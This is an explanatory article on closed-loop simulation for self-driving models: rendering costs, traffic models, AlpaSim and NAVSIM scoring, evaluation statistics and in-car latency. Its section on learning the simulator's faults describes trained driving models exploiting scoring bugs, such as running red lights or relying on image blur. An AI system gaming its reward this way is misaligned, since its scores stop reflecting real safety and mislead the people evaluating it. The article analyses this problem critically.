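A 20-second clip at 10 steps a second has 200 steps. A car with 14 cameras needs 14 images at each step, or 2,800 in total. Nvidia and Li Auto report that NuRec renders 100 images a second at 1080p on an RTX PRO 6000, a professional graphics card, so rendering one run would take 28 seconds. NuRec can accept a request for several cameras at once, but it renders them one after another, so each extra camera adds rendering time.

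The table shows how the time changes with the number of cameras and the use of Harmonizer, the repair model from the previous section. The rendering and repair speeds come from different GPUs, so the totals are approximate.

| Cameras | Images per run | Rendering only | With Harmonizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 8 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 6 | 1,200 | 12 seconds | 4½ minutes |
| 14 | 2,800 | 28 seconds | 10½ minutes |

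For 10,000 scenes with 14 cameras, one GPU would need about 78 hours for rendering alone, and 72 days with Harmonizer. A hundred GPUs would cut these times to 47 minutes and 17 hours. Rendering thousands of scenes is practical for a large developer, but repairing every image with Harmonizer is much harder to justify. The computing time may be why Nvidia left Harmonizer off for the initial runs of the AlpaSim competition and planned to use it only for the final runs of one track. Teams could make only three official submissions a month, to protect what the organisers call "limited evaluation capacity".

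These figures don't include the driving model's computing time. Gao and colleagues' model is fairly small and takes 42 milliseconds per step on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, adding about 8 seconds to a run. A model with 10 billion parameters would normally take longer.

AlpaSim can offset part of this delay by working on several scenes at once. If rendering takes 0.14 seconds per step and the driving model takes 0.1 seconds, one scene takes 0.24 seconds per step. With two scenes, the renderer can work on one while the driving model plans for the other. The renderer is then always busy, and AlpaSim completes a step every 0.14 seconds, which is over 40% less time per step. If the driving model is the slower part, developers can run more copies of it on other GPUs.

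### When the other cars are recordings

The simplest way to move the other road users is to replay their recorded positions. They then behave exactly as the real people did, and every driving model meets the same traffic, but they don't react to the ego vehicle.

Suppose the human driver waited behind the van and then pulled out, and the car behind followed a second later. In the simulation, the driving model is more cautious and keeps waiting. If the following car starts 4 metres behind and accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, it covers the gap in 2.3 seconds and hits the ego vehicle 3.3 seconds after the human would have left. A real driver in the car behind would have stayed put. The same thing can happen if the model brakes earlier than the human did.

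This happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Making the car stop where the human had stopped, and for as long, brought no measurable improvement, partly because a replayed vehicle could hit the car from behind if it stopped on time but set off late. *RAD* (2025), which used Gaussian scenes to train a driving model, also lists replayed traffic as a limitation.

Replay can also make a test too easy. If an oncoming driver slowed to let the human driver pass the van, the replayed car slows for the driving model too, even if the model did nothing to signal that it would pull out.

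The problem gets worse the more the ego vehicle's timing differs from the human driver's. Gao and colleagues examined 35 collisions in which the ego vehicle hit something in front and the human's timing was known. In 31 of them, the ego vehicle was ahead of the human, typically by 2 seconds. Pulling out 2 seconds early in front of crossing traffic is clearly bad driving, but some of the other drivers might have braked in time. The replay counts all of these as crashes, so it can't show how many would have been near misses.

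### Traffic that reacts

Reactive traffic solves this by calculating how each road user responds. One of Li Auto's two traffic models is the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead. In its usual form, the following car's acceleration is

$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

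Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its driver's preferred speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δ*v* how fast the gap is closing. The desired gap, *s*\*, depends on a minimum distance *s*₀, a time gap *T*, the maximum acceleration *a* and a comfortable braking rate *b*.

Suppose a simulated car is following the ego vehicle at 10 metres a second when the ego vehicle brakes to 6. With typical settings (*v*₀ = 15, *s*₀ = 2, *T* = 1.5, *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2, in metres and seconds), the desired gap is 28.5 metres. If the actual gap is 15 metres, the following car brakes at 4.2 metres per second squared, which is firm but realistic. If the gap is only 8 metres, the formula gives 17.9, about twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. Unless the developer limits the braking, the simulated car avoids a crash that a real one could not. The formula also assumes that the driver is always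 paying attention, and it covers only following, so it can't represent a driver who swerves or waves the ego vehicle through.

Neural traffic models learn from recordings and can reproduce more of this behaviour. Li Auto's second model is one, and Nvidia has said it will add another, CAT-K ("closest among top K"), to AlpaSim. During training, CAT-K moves the simulated road users itself, each time choosing the move closest to the recording from its *K* most probable ones. This trains it to recover from its own small errors.

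The best-known public test of realism for such models is Waymo's Sim Agents challenge. A traffic model gets about a second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next 8 seconds. The scoring program measures speeds, accelerations, distances between road users, collisions and departures from the road, then estimates how probable the real values are given the spread of the 32 versions. A model that always produces the same careful traffic scores badly, because real traffic often falls outside its narrow range.

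This is a sensible test of ordinary traffic, but most recordings show people responding to a competent human driver, so they contain little evidence of how people respond when a driving model does something odd, such as stopping halfway through a turn. A traffic model can therefore score well and still be wrong in the situations where a robotaxi developer needs it most. Nvidia and Li Auto give no realism score for either of Li Auto's traffic models.

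Li Auto uses replay for standard tests because the results are easier to reproduce, and reserves reactive traffic for complicated interactions such as cut-ins and emergency braking. To reduce the errors of replay, it has the ego vehicle follow the recorded path until a chosen moment, such as just before the car reaches the van, when the driving model takes control. The ego vehicle and the traffic are then synchronized at the handover, and the model has real images in its memory. The vehicle and the traffic can still fall out of sync afterwards, so this works best for short tests.

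### Nvidia and Li Auto's account of simulation at scale

A joint report by Nvidia, the vendor, and Li Auto, a customer, gives the most detailed public description of NuRec in large-scale use. Two Nvidia employees and three Li Auto employees wrote it, and no outsider has checked its figures.

Li Auto starts with images from seven cameras, lidar points and the car's estimated motion. It discards frames with poor labels, corrects the car's recorded position and separates the scene into layers. It then fits Gaussians with its own software, which includes Nvidia's 3DGUT method.

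A new version of the reconstruction software has to pass several checks. Li Auto compares rendered images and lidar readings with the recordings, and runs detectors for objects, lanes and free space on both. It then replays the original drive through the new scene and looks for flicker or wrong colours. Finally, it lets the driving software control the car and compares the resulting path with the recorded one. Li Auto treats a large difference as a sign that the reconstruction is at fault. This makes sense if the same software drove the car originally, although the controller could still be responsible. If a human was driving, the software may have made a different choice.

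Nvidia says its own system builds 4,000 scenes and evaluates 4 million clips a day. The company reports 3.33 six-camera reconstructions an hour on one RTX PRO 6000, or 18 minutes each. This is much faster than the 75 minutes in *Instant NuRec*, though the clips and hardware may differ. At that speed, 50 GPUs could build all 4,000 scenes in a day. If the 4 million evaluations were all 20-second runs with six cameras at 10 images a second, rendering them would take about 560 GPUs. That estimate is rough because Nvidia's report doesn't define a clip evaluation. Still, driving through scenes appears to take most of the computing, with about 1,000 evaluations for every new reconstruction.

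Li Auto says it does hundreds of thousands of evaluations and training runs a day, using a library of millions of clips. Using one set of Gaussians for both cameras and lidar cut its reconstruction costs by about half. Eight GPUs working together finish a scene four times as fast as a single GPU, which helps when an engineer needs it urgently. For a large batch, giving each GPU its own scene is more efficient.

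The report also describes some problems. Fast vehicles can break apart in the reconstruction if the software doesn't account for the different times at which the camera and lidar recorded them. Nvidia also says that Harmonizer usually lowers scores on image-quality and perception tests, even though the pictures look better. It suspects this happens because the cameras differ from those in Harmonizer's training data, and recommends retraining with at least 3,000 pairs of images from the customer's own cameras. Without retraining, Harmonizer could make the simulation less accurate.

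Less information is available about how well the simulation reproduces real driving. Li Auto groups similar events, such as unprotected left turns, and calculates how consistently the simulator reproduces each group. This is a good way to find weak spots, but the report includes no results. The report also describes a set of 400,000 clips that gives rare events extra weight and yet matches "the actual frequency of edge-case scenarios". A set can't do both unless Li Auto corrects for the extra weight when it calculates the results, and the report doesn't mention doing so.

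### Training in the same loop

Nvidia's *AlpaGym* uses AlpaSim to train driving models as well as test them, through the reinforcement learning described earlier. It scores each drive in the simulator, updates the model and sends the new weights back for the next round. Training requires far more runs than a single test because the model drives each scene repeatedly as it improves. Training the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 this way requires at least two GPUs, and the full public set of scenes takes up about 1.5 terabytes of disk space.

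Gao and colleagues used a method that needs less compute. They let their model drive and recorded where it went wrong. A program with access to the map then calculated how to get back, for example from a point 1.2 metres outside the correct line through a turn. The model learned to imitate these corrections. Five rounds took about 36 GPU-hours in total and raised the average score from 0.766 to 0.907.

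The improvement was almost entirely in steering. The car left the road or its route in 16 scenes, down from 56, while collisions with something in front stayed at 15. This isn't surprising, because none of the corrections involved slowing down. Gao and colleagues considered this approach suitable for replayed traffic. Learning when to yield would be hard in such a simulation, because if the car sensibly waits, a replayed vehicle can hit it from behind.

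### Learning the simulator's faults

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. If one attempt happens to benefit from a fault in the simulator, training makes similar attempts more likely, and after thousands of rounds the model may depend on the fault.

AlpaSim has had several faults that a model could exploit. Gao and colleagues mention that the competition's scoring program ignores traffic lights. A model trained to make progress under that scoring could learn to drive through a red light whenever the junction is clear. In the competition's second track, the organisers found that the check for leaving the road had been switched off, so a model would not have been penalised for cutting across a pavement. They have since corrected several scoring errors and recalculated the results. Their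 rules allow them to disqualify teams that try to exploit the simulator, but this does little to prevent a model from learning to exploit a fault during training without its team intending it.

A model could also learn to rely on flaws in the simulated images. NuRec's scenes become less accurate away from the recorded path, so the model might treat blur as a sign that it has drifted and steer back towards the sharper view. It would appear to keep its lane very well in the simulator, but it would lose this cue on a real street, where the view stays sharp wherever the car goes.

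People can also fit a system too closely to a benchmark without reinforcement learning. The competition penalises slow driving, so Gao and colleagues designed their training targets to speed the car up but never slow it down. They also kept the target speed from dropping below the starting speed unless there was a curve or a vehicle ahead. They acknowledge that these choices may help explain why the car was usually ahead of the human driver when it hit something, but they didn't test this.

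One way to look for such problems is to run the trained model in a different simulator. Without further training, Gao and colleagues' model scored 0.460 in HUGSIM and 49.4 in Odyssey, compared with 0.182 and 11.2 for the original openpilot. This is good evidence that the model learned more than AlpaSim's peculiarities. The Odyssey result is somewhat weaker evidence because 68 of the 100 routes share recordings with the training data. Both simulators also use reconstructed scenes, and the Odyssey test has non-reactive traffic, so a model could carry some faults from one simulator to another without losing points.

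## How a simulated drive is scored

A closed-loop run produces a log of where the ego vehicle and the other road users were at each step. In the evaluation layer, a developer chooses the scenes, runs the driving model in them, measures each run, and decides whether to proceed with the new version.

In its joint report with Nvidia, Li Auto divides its scene library into general driving, parking, traffic signals, tests of particular weaknesses, and a "must-solve set" of difficult events from its fleet, including some that required an intervention.

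### The basic measures

| Measure | Usual definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Share of scenes in which the ego vehicle hits something | 12 of 1,000 scenes, or 1.2% |
| At-fault collision | A collision that the scoring rules blame on the ego vehicle | It scrapes the double-parked van's mirror |
| Off-road | The ego vehicle crosses the edge of the road | A wheel goes over the kerb |
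| Time to collision | Time until two objects would collide at their current velocities | 15 metres behind the van at 10 metres a second, or 1.5 seconds |
| Progress | Distance covered along the recorded path, as a share of its length | 60 of 100 metres, or 0.6 |
| Comfort | How often acceleration stays within a limit | No hard braking behind the van |
| Distance between incidents | Total distance driven, divided by the number of incidents | 50 kilometres with 20 incidents, or 2.5 kilometres |

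Scoring rules vary between benchmarks. *CCIL* (2023) counts a car as off-road in one dataset when a corner is more than 0.3 metres outside the drivable area, and it counts acceleration above 3 metres per second squared as uncomfortable. Under AlpaSim's off-road rule, according to *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), the car fails if it touches a road edge while any part of it is outside the lane area.

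Time to collision can miss dangerous driving. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics* defines it for constant velocity, so a car that passes the van at high speed with a 10-centimetre gap has an infinite time to collision. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a measure for crossing paths called post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. If a cyclist leaves the space beside the van 0.8 seconds before the ego vehicle enters it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

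### How AlpaSim scores a scene

In the 2026 AlpaSim competition, a scene scores 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more from the route. Otherwise the score is

$$s=\min\left(\frac{p}{0.8},\,1\right)$$

where *p* is the car's progress relative to the human driver's. Suppose the human covered 100 metres in the van scene. A model that passes the van and covers 85 metres scores 1, and one that covers 60 metres scores 0.75. If the model stops behind the van after 30 metres and stays there, it scores 0.375. If it scrapes the mirror it scores 0, the same as if it had run someone over.

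This scoring can reward reckless driving. If a model scores 0.375 for waiting and 1 for passing safely, passing has the higher expected score as long as the chance of a crash is below 62.5%. The mean score is a poor measure of safety, so it makes sense that the competition also publishes the distance between at-fault incidents.

AlpaSim's at-fault rule covers impacts to the front and sides of the ego vehicle but not the rear, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026). This is reasonable with replayed traffic, because the car behind can't brake. But it also means the ego vehicle isn't counted as at fault if it stops for no reason and is hit from behind.

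*Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) describes GuardLTF, the system that won the competition's nuPlan track. GuardLTF holds a stationary car until its rules allow it to move. Replayed vehicles ran into the held car from behind in 76 scenes. That number fell to 39 after the team let the car creep forward on a clear road. None of these collisions counted as the car's fault.

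A rear-end collision can still lower the score because, in AlpaSim's default protocol, measurement stops at the first collision of any type and later progress does not count. Measurement also stops when the car is 4 metres from the recorded path. This limit keeps the car close to where NuRec's images are reliable, but a model that sensibly moves two lanes over also fails.

The off-road rule can fail a car for following the human driver's path. Shu and colleagues examined 69 off-road failures, and in 11 the car was on that path when the scoring program first marked it off-road. Either the human drove over the edge of the road or the map was wrong. Developers can find such scenes by scoring the recorded human drive with the same program.

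### Two numbers with nearly the same name

The "AlpaSim Score" in Nvidia's announcements is different from the competition's scene score. Nvidia reports 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5, but the scene score can't exceed 1. The announcement doesn't give a unit, but the number is probably the distance in kilometres between at-fault incidents, a measure that *Alpamayo-R1* also used.

Results in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a report on a competing driving model, fit this interpretation. The model had an at-fault close encounter in 11% of scenes, left the road in 12%, and scored 0.37. If the score is in kilometres, the model drove about 85 metres per scene, which is plausible for a 20-second city drive with 48% progress.

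The same report gives Alpamayo 1.5 a score of 0.45, a third of Nvidia's figure. It also shows that driving slowly can help the score. The model DriveWAM scored 0.53, higher than Alpamayo 1.5, although it made only 35% progress.

Nvidia's older scores are also hard to compare with its new ones. *Alpamayo R1 10B* reports a score of 0.73 ± 0.01 for the first Alpamayo on 910 scenes. Version 1.5 scores almost twice as high on 913 scenes, but its margin of error is ten times as wide, at ± 0.10. Such a large change in the margin suggests that Nvidia also changed the test or how it calculates the margin.

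### NAVSIM, between open and closed loop

NAVSIM, a public benchmark from 2024, saves computation by not rendering new images at every step. The driving model receives real images and plans once, and a simple controller then follows the plan for 4 seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model gets no feedback on its actions, so it can't correct a mistake or make it worse. But unlike an ordinary open-loop test, NAVSIM can show that a plan would hit the van.

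*The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS)* describes how NAVSIM combines its measures. The formula is

$$\text{PDMS}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,TTC+5\,EP+2\,C}{12}$$

*NC* is 1 if the car has no at-fault collision, 0.5 after some collisions with static objects, and 0 after other at-fault collisions. *DAC* is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. *TTC* is 1 if the car keeps a safe time to collision, and *C* is 1 if it drives comfortably. *EP* measures the car's progress on a scale from 0 to 1.

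A plan that passes the van safely and comfortably with progress of 0.8 scores 11/12, or 0.92. If the car also gets too close to an oncoming vehicle without hitting it, the score falls to 0.5. AlpaSim's competition score would not change, because it doesn't include near misses.

The second version of NAVSIM introduced an extended score, EPDMS. According to the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, it adds driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. EPDMS also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one, which helps when the map is wrong.

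NAVSIM added a two-stage test set, navhard, in April 2025. The model first plans from real images, then from images that the developers rendered in advance from nearby positions. Results from the positions closest to where the first plan leads count most. This setup tests whether the model can recover from a mistake, and it requires no rendering during the test.

Other benchmarks combine the measures differently. Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, calculates a driving score by multiplying the share of a route the car completes by a penalty for infractions, and separately counts how many routes the car completes successfully. In the work-zone tests reported in *WZPlanner* (2026), one model had the best driving score and another had the best success rate.

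### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Gao and colleagues tested six models on NAVSIM and three closed-loop benchmarks. NAVSIM's score is out of 100 here.

| Model | NAVSIM | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
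| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

DrivoR ranks first on NAVSIM but fails half of the AlpaSim scenes. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. It is −0.6 between NAVSIM and AlpaSim, 0.3 for HUGSIM and 0.1 for Odyssey.

These correlations are not reliable. Py123d_garage and Lao Siji trained in AlpaSim, which gave them a large advantage there. Without them, the correlation between NAVSIM and AlpaSim among the remaining four models is −0.2. That figure uses openpilot's score with a speed-control layer that Gao and colleagues added. Using its score without the layer, 0.245, changes the correlation to 0.8. Gao and colleagues chose not to calculate a correlation from so few models, and this sensitivity supports their decision.

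A comparison within one family of models avoids some of these problems. When Gao and colleagues trained their model longer on recorded drives, it had the lowest open-loop displacement error in its family but also the largest increase in at-fault failures in AlpaSim among the variants compared.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that Codevilla and colleagues had also found limited correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results in earlier CARLA tests, though only in the simulator's two simplest towns. Open-loop tests are still an easy way to reject a model that plans badly from the recorded path, but they are much less useful for choosing between two good models.

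### How many scenes are enough?

Suppose a model causes 12 collisions in 1,000 scenes. The measured rate is 1.2%, but another 1,000 scenes of the same kind would probably give a different number. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of scenes, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 0.7% to 2.1%, so the true rate could be almost twice the measured one. With 120 collisions in 10,000 scenes, it narrows to about 1.0% to 1.4%.

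The formula assumes that the scenes are independent. Shu and colleagues' 3,625 validation scenes came from only 21 recording sessions, and scenes from the same session often share streets and weather. The researchers therefore used a bootstrap. They repeatedly drew whole sessions at random, recalculated the result each time, and reported the range containing 95% of the recalculated values.

Small tests can reverse a ranking. *SIMFORGE D1.5* compares three versions of Alpamayo 1.5 on 94 scenes, and the version that uses the FlashDrive software has the highest mean score, 0.72. *alpamayo distillation* compares the same three on 32 scenes, and there the FlashDrive version has the lowest mean score, 0.59. It passed 20 of the 32 scenes, which gives a Wilson interval of 45% to 77%. The other two versions passed 75%, which is within that interval, so the result doesn't show that FlashDrive made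 the driving worse.

### Why both models should drive the same scenes

Some scenes are hard for almost every model. If two models drive different scenes, one may simply get more of the hard ones. Running both on the same scenes removes this source of error. Suppose the results on 1,000 scenes are:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 935 | 5 |
| Old model fails | 20 | 40 |

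The old model fails 60 scenes and the new one 45, an improvement of 1.5 percentage points. With separate sets of 1,000 scenes, the 95% interval for the improvement would be about −0.5 to 3.5 points, so the new model might be worse. With the same scenes, only the 25 on which the models differ add uncertainty. The standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where *b* is 20 and *c* is 5. This gives an interval of about 0.5 to 2.5 points, which is good evidence of an improvement. With different scenes, each model would need about 4,000 to reach the same precision. The saving is smaller when the models have few failures in common.

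Shu and colleagues compared GuardLTF with the model it builds on, scene by scene. GuardLTF scored higher in 411 scenes, lower in 176 and the same in the other 3,038. The average improvement was 0.021, with an interval of 0.010 to 0.028.

Training also adds randomness. Gao and colleagues trained their final model three times with different random seeds and got scores of 0.908, 0.912 and 0.902. When they had only one training run, they treated differences below 0.034 as too small to interpret.

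### How a test set can mislead

Almost any new model looks better than the old one when both are tested only on scenes the old one failed. In the example above, the new model passes 20 of the old model's 60 failures. If it also failed 20 scenes that the old model passed, instead of 5, it would be no better overall, but it would still pass a third of the old model's failures. Li Auto's must-solve set is useful for checking known problems, but it can't measure overall improvement unless Li Auto also tests other scenes.

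*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* chooses hard scenes more fairly, selecting 100 based on the recorded car's speed and turning, without using any model's results. However, the set isn't designed to include more collision risks, so it mainly tests difficult steering and speed control.

Scores can also be too high when a system is tested on the same scenes used to develop it. Shu and colleagues added six small rules to GuardLTF after studying individual failures. The rules removed 10 failures in the scenes the team had studied, but none of the 25 failures in 1,791 other scenes. Gao and colleagues used their 433 test scenes to choose the training method and the version they submitted, so their score of 0.907 is probably somewhat too high. They acknowledge this and treat the competition's hidden scenes as the real test.

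The risk is greater with reinforcement learning because Nvidia recommends building the AlpaGym reward from AlpaSim's measures where possible. Developers therefore need to test on separate scenes, preferably with some measures that the reward doesn't include.

The average score can also rise even when collisions increase. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), a method for choosing among Alpamayo 1.5's candidate paths raised the mean score on 100 NuRec scenes by 0.052 with one camera and 0.032 with four. The car left the road less often and made more progress, but it collided slightly more often.

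The collision rate counts a scraped mirror the same as a pedestrian's death. If the old model scrapes 12 mirrors and the new one scrapes 10 and hits one pedestrian, the rate falls from 12 to 11 per 1,000. Foretellix includes measures of crash severity, such as Delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash. When a car hits a pedestrian, the impact speed is more informative than Delta-V, because the car barely slows down.

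### Results from the 2026 competition

Scenes in the competition's PAI-AV track, which uses NuRec, last about 20 seconds, according to *Argus* (2026). The nuPlan track has 5.5-second scenes from another reconstruction system, WorldEngine. Nvidia took the hidden PAI-AV scenes from nine countries, including Japan, Germany and the United States.

PAI-AV submissions closed on 31 October 2026. This is the track in which Lao Siji came third, with a capability score of 2497. Submissions to the nuPlan track closed on 16 November, and Shu and colleagues report these final results on 1,000 hidden scenes:

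| Entry | Capability score | Mean scene score | Kilometres per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardLTF (lite) | 2573 | 0.969 | 1.77 |
| GuardLTF (+lead) | 2552 | 0.975 | 3.55 |
| GuardLTF (safeguards) | 2548 | 0.971 | 1.96 |
| GuardLTF (full) | 2535 | 0.976 | 2.28 |
| LTF, organisers' best entry | 2478 | 0.944 | 0.98 |
| LTF, public version | 2444 | 0.921 | 0.83 |
| DiffusionDrive | 1147 | 0.778 | 0.27 |
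| GTRS-Dense | 1080 | 0.762 | 0.41 |

The winning entry has the lowest mean score and the shortest distance between incidents of the four GuardLTF versions. It won because the organisers rank teams by the capability score, which comes from item response theory, a method for analysing exams. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability *θ* passes a scene of difficulty *b* is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

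A program estimates the abilities and difficulties together, so a hard scene can count differently from an easy one. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer participants than the human exams for which researchers developed the standard tools. The abilities may also form clusters, as they do here.

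The 95% intervals for the GuardLTF versions are about 300 points wide, so their order means little. If the winner's interval is symmetric, it includes the public version of LTF's score of 2444. The paired comparison on the validation scenes is stronger evidence that GuardLTF improves on LTF.

The distances between incidents are also uncertain. GuardLTF drove about 23 metres per scene on the validation set. At that rate, 1,000 scenes cover 23 kilometres, so 3.55 kilometres per incident means 6 or 7 incidents, and 2.28 kilometres means about 10.

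### Deciding whether a new version goes forward

Li Auto promotes a new version of its reconstruction software if important measures improve and none gets unexpectedly worse. A developer could use the same rule for a driving model, but a small test may fail to detect that the model has become worse.

Suppose the old model has 12 collisions in 1,000 scenes and the new one has 14, with 6 new collisions and 4 that no longer happen. The increase is 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8 points. A developer who rejects a model only when the increase is statistically clear would approve this one, even though its collision rate could have risen by two thirds.

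It is safer to choose the largest acceptable increase before the test and to approve the model only if the whole interval lies below it. With a limit of 0.3 points, this model would need more scenes or more work before approval. Engineers should also examine each of the 6 new collisions, because even one that would kill a pedestrian may be enough to stop the release.

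## The computer in the car

A driving model that does well in simulation still has to run in a car, where it has less memory and power than in a data centre and must respond to traffic in real time. Nvidia's current hardware for this is DRIVE Hyperion 10, which *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions*, also from Nvidia, calls Hyperion.

### What the sensors add

In September 2026, Nvidia listed 14 cameras, nine radars, three lidars and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Nvidia's specification table and Fierce Sensors' *Sensors are key to Nvidia tie-up with Uber for 100k robotaxis* both list only one lidar. Nvidia may have added two, or the number may depend on the car. The difference matters because a car with one lidar has no backup if that lidar fails.

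| Sensor | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Colour and detail, such as brake lights, signs and a cyclist's raised arm | Glare, darkness, a dirty lens |
| Radar | Distance and closing speed, even in fog | A coarse picture |
| Lidar | Accurate shapes and distances, day or night | Heavy rain, snow and fog |
| Ultrasonic | Distance to things a few metres away, such as a kerb | Short range |

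The specification table also lists four cameras inside the cabin and microphones outside, which could pick up a siren before the ambulance comes into view.

None of the released Alpamayo models uses radar or lidar. In a car with an Alpamayo model, the more conventional driving software that runs alongside it presumably uses those sensors.

Nvidia's public demonstrations used simpler hardware. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes a drive through San Francisco using only cameras, radar and a processor about a quarter as fast as one Thor chip. Quartz notes that Nvidia classes its Mercedes demonstration car as enhanced Level 2, so a human driver is responsible for it. Good drives in such a car don't show how Hyperion 10 handles a chip or lidar failure.

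### How fast a Thor chip is

Each of Hyperion 10's two DRIVE AGX Thor chips can perform up to 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers (INT8), or 2,000 trillion on 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4). The FP4 figure is higher because each number uses half as many bits. But four bits can represent only 16 values, so the network has to work with heavily rounded numbers. In INT8, Thor is about four times as fast as Nvidia's previous car chip, Orin, which performs 254 trillion operations a second.

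These are peak rates, and memory bandwidth often keeps a language model from reaching them. Nvidia gives Thor's memory bandwidth as 273 gigabytes a second. The chip normally has to read all of the language model's weights to produce one token. Alpamayo 1's backbone has 8.2 billion parameters, which take up 16.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so each token takes at least 60 milliseconds. A 16-token explanation would take almost a second, and the action expert would still have to produce the path.

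With 4 bits per parameter, the explanation would take about a quarter of a second. A 2-billion-parameter model such as Alpamayo 2 Edge would need about 0.06 seconds at the same precision. These are lower limits for the reasoning alone, but they show why Nvidia made a small version for the car. The largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, wouldn't fit in Thor's 64 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. According to Nvidia, it needed about 70 gigabytes in a test with seven cameras.

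### From a camera frame to the steering

Suppose a robotaxi is approaching the double-parked van at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) when the van's door begins to open. A camera records the door and sends the image to a Thor chip, which prepares it for the driving model. The model plans a new path, other software checks the path, and a controller converts it into commands for the steering and brakes. The table gives a possible time for each step. The model's 100 milliseconds are close to a figure Nvidia has published, and the other times are rough assumptions.

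| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing and reading the image | 30 ms | 0.45 m |
| Transferring and preparing it | 20 ms | 0.30 m |
| Planning a path | 100 ms | 1.50 m |
| Checking the path | 10 ms | 0.15 m |
| Calculating the commands | 10 ms | 0.15 m |
| Brakes and steering respond | 80 ms | 1.20 m |
| **Total** | **250 ms** | **3.75 m** |

If the model uses 10 images a second and the door opens just after one is taken, the car waits up to another 100 milliseconds for the next. During the delay, the controller keeps following the previous plan, which doesn't account for the open door.

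For comparison, *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) reports a mean time of 296 milliseconds for a driving computer in controlled tests. At this speed, a car travels 4.4 metres in that time. The paper gives no strict upper limit and warns that the time could vary more in scenes with many objects. A robotaxi needs such a limit because its computer may be slowest in the busiest traffic.

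### How long Alpamayo takes

The published measurements closest to Hyperion's hardware come from Jetson Thor, the version of the chip for robots. In *FlashDrive* (2026), Li, Liang and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 on Jetson Thor and on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card. The table also includes a road-test figure from Nvidia and results from *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), which compared driving models in a laboratory and in a vehicle.

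| Model | Hardware | Time per plan | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1, research version | RTX PRO 6000 | 99 ms | 1.5 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | RTX PRO 6000 | 717 ms | 10.8 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | RTX PRO 6000 | 151 ms | 2.3 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Jetson Thor | 3,770 ms | 57 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | Jetson Thor | 944 ms | 14 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, running alone | GPU in a test vehicle | 1,337 ms | 20 m |
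| Alpamayo 1.5, full load | GPU in a test vehicle | 2,014 ms | 30 m |

The figures of 99 and 717 milliseconds are hard to reconcile, since both come from the same type of card. The research version was probably a smaller or more heavily optimised network than the one Nvidia released. Neither figure shows how fast the model would run on a car's chip.

FlashDrive saves time at every stage. It processes only the newest image from each camera and reuses earlier results for the older ones. A small network drafts several words of reasoning at once, and the large one checks them together. FlashDrive also skips the half of the action expert's steps in which the path hardly changes, and stores the backbone's weights in 4 bits each.

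Even so, 944 milliseconds is too slow for city driving. In the time budget above, it would raise the total delay from 250 to 1,094 milliseconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop, and the delay would add another 16 metres.

Planning several candidate paths takes longer. On Jetson Thor, six candidates took 14.6 seconds, or 1.5 seconds with FlashDrive. Alpamayo 1 writes a separate explanation for each candidate. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed the model to use one explanation for all the candidates and removed unnecessary memory copying. These changes cut the run time by up to 69%. The paths stayed about as varied, which suggests that differences between the explanations have little effect on the path, although the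 original explanations may have been very similar.

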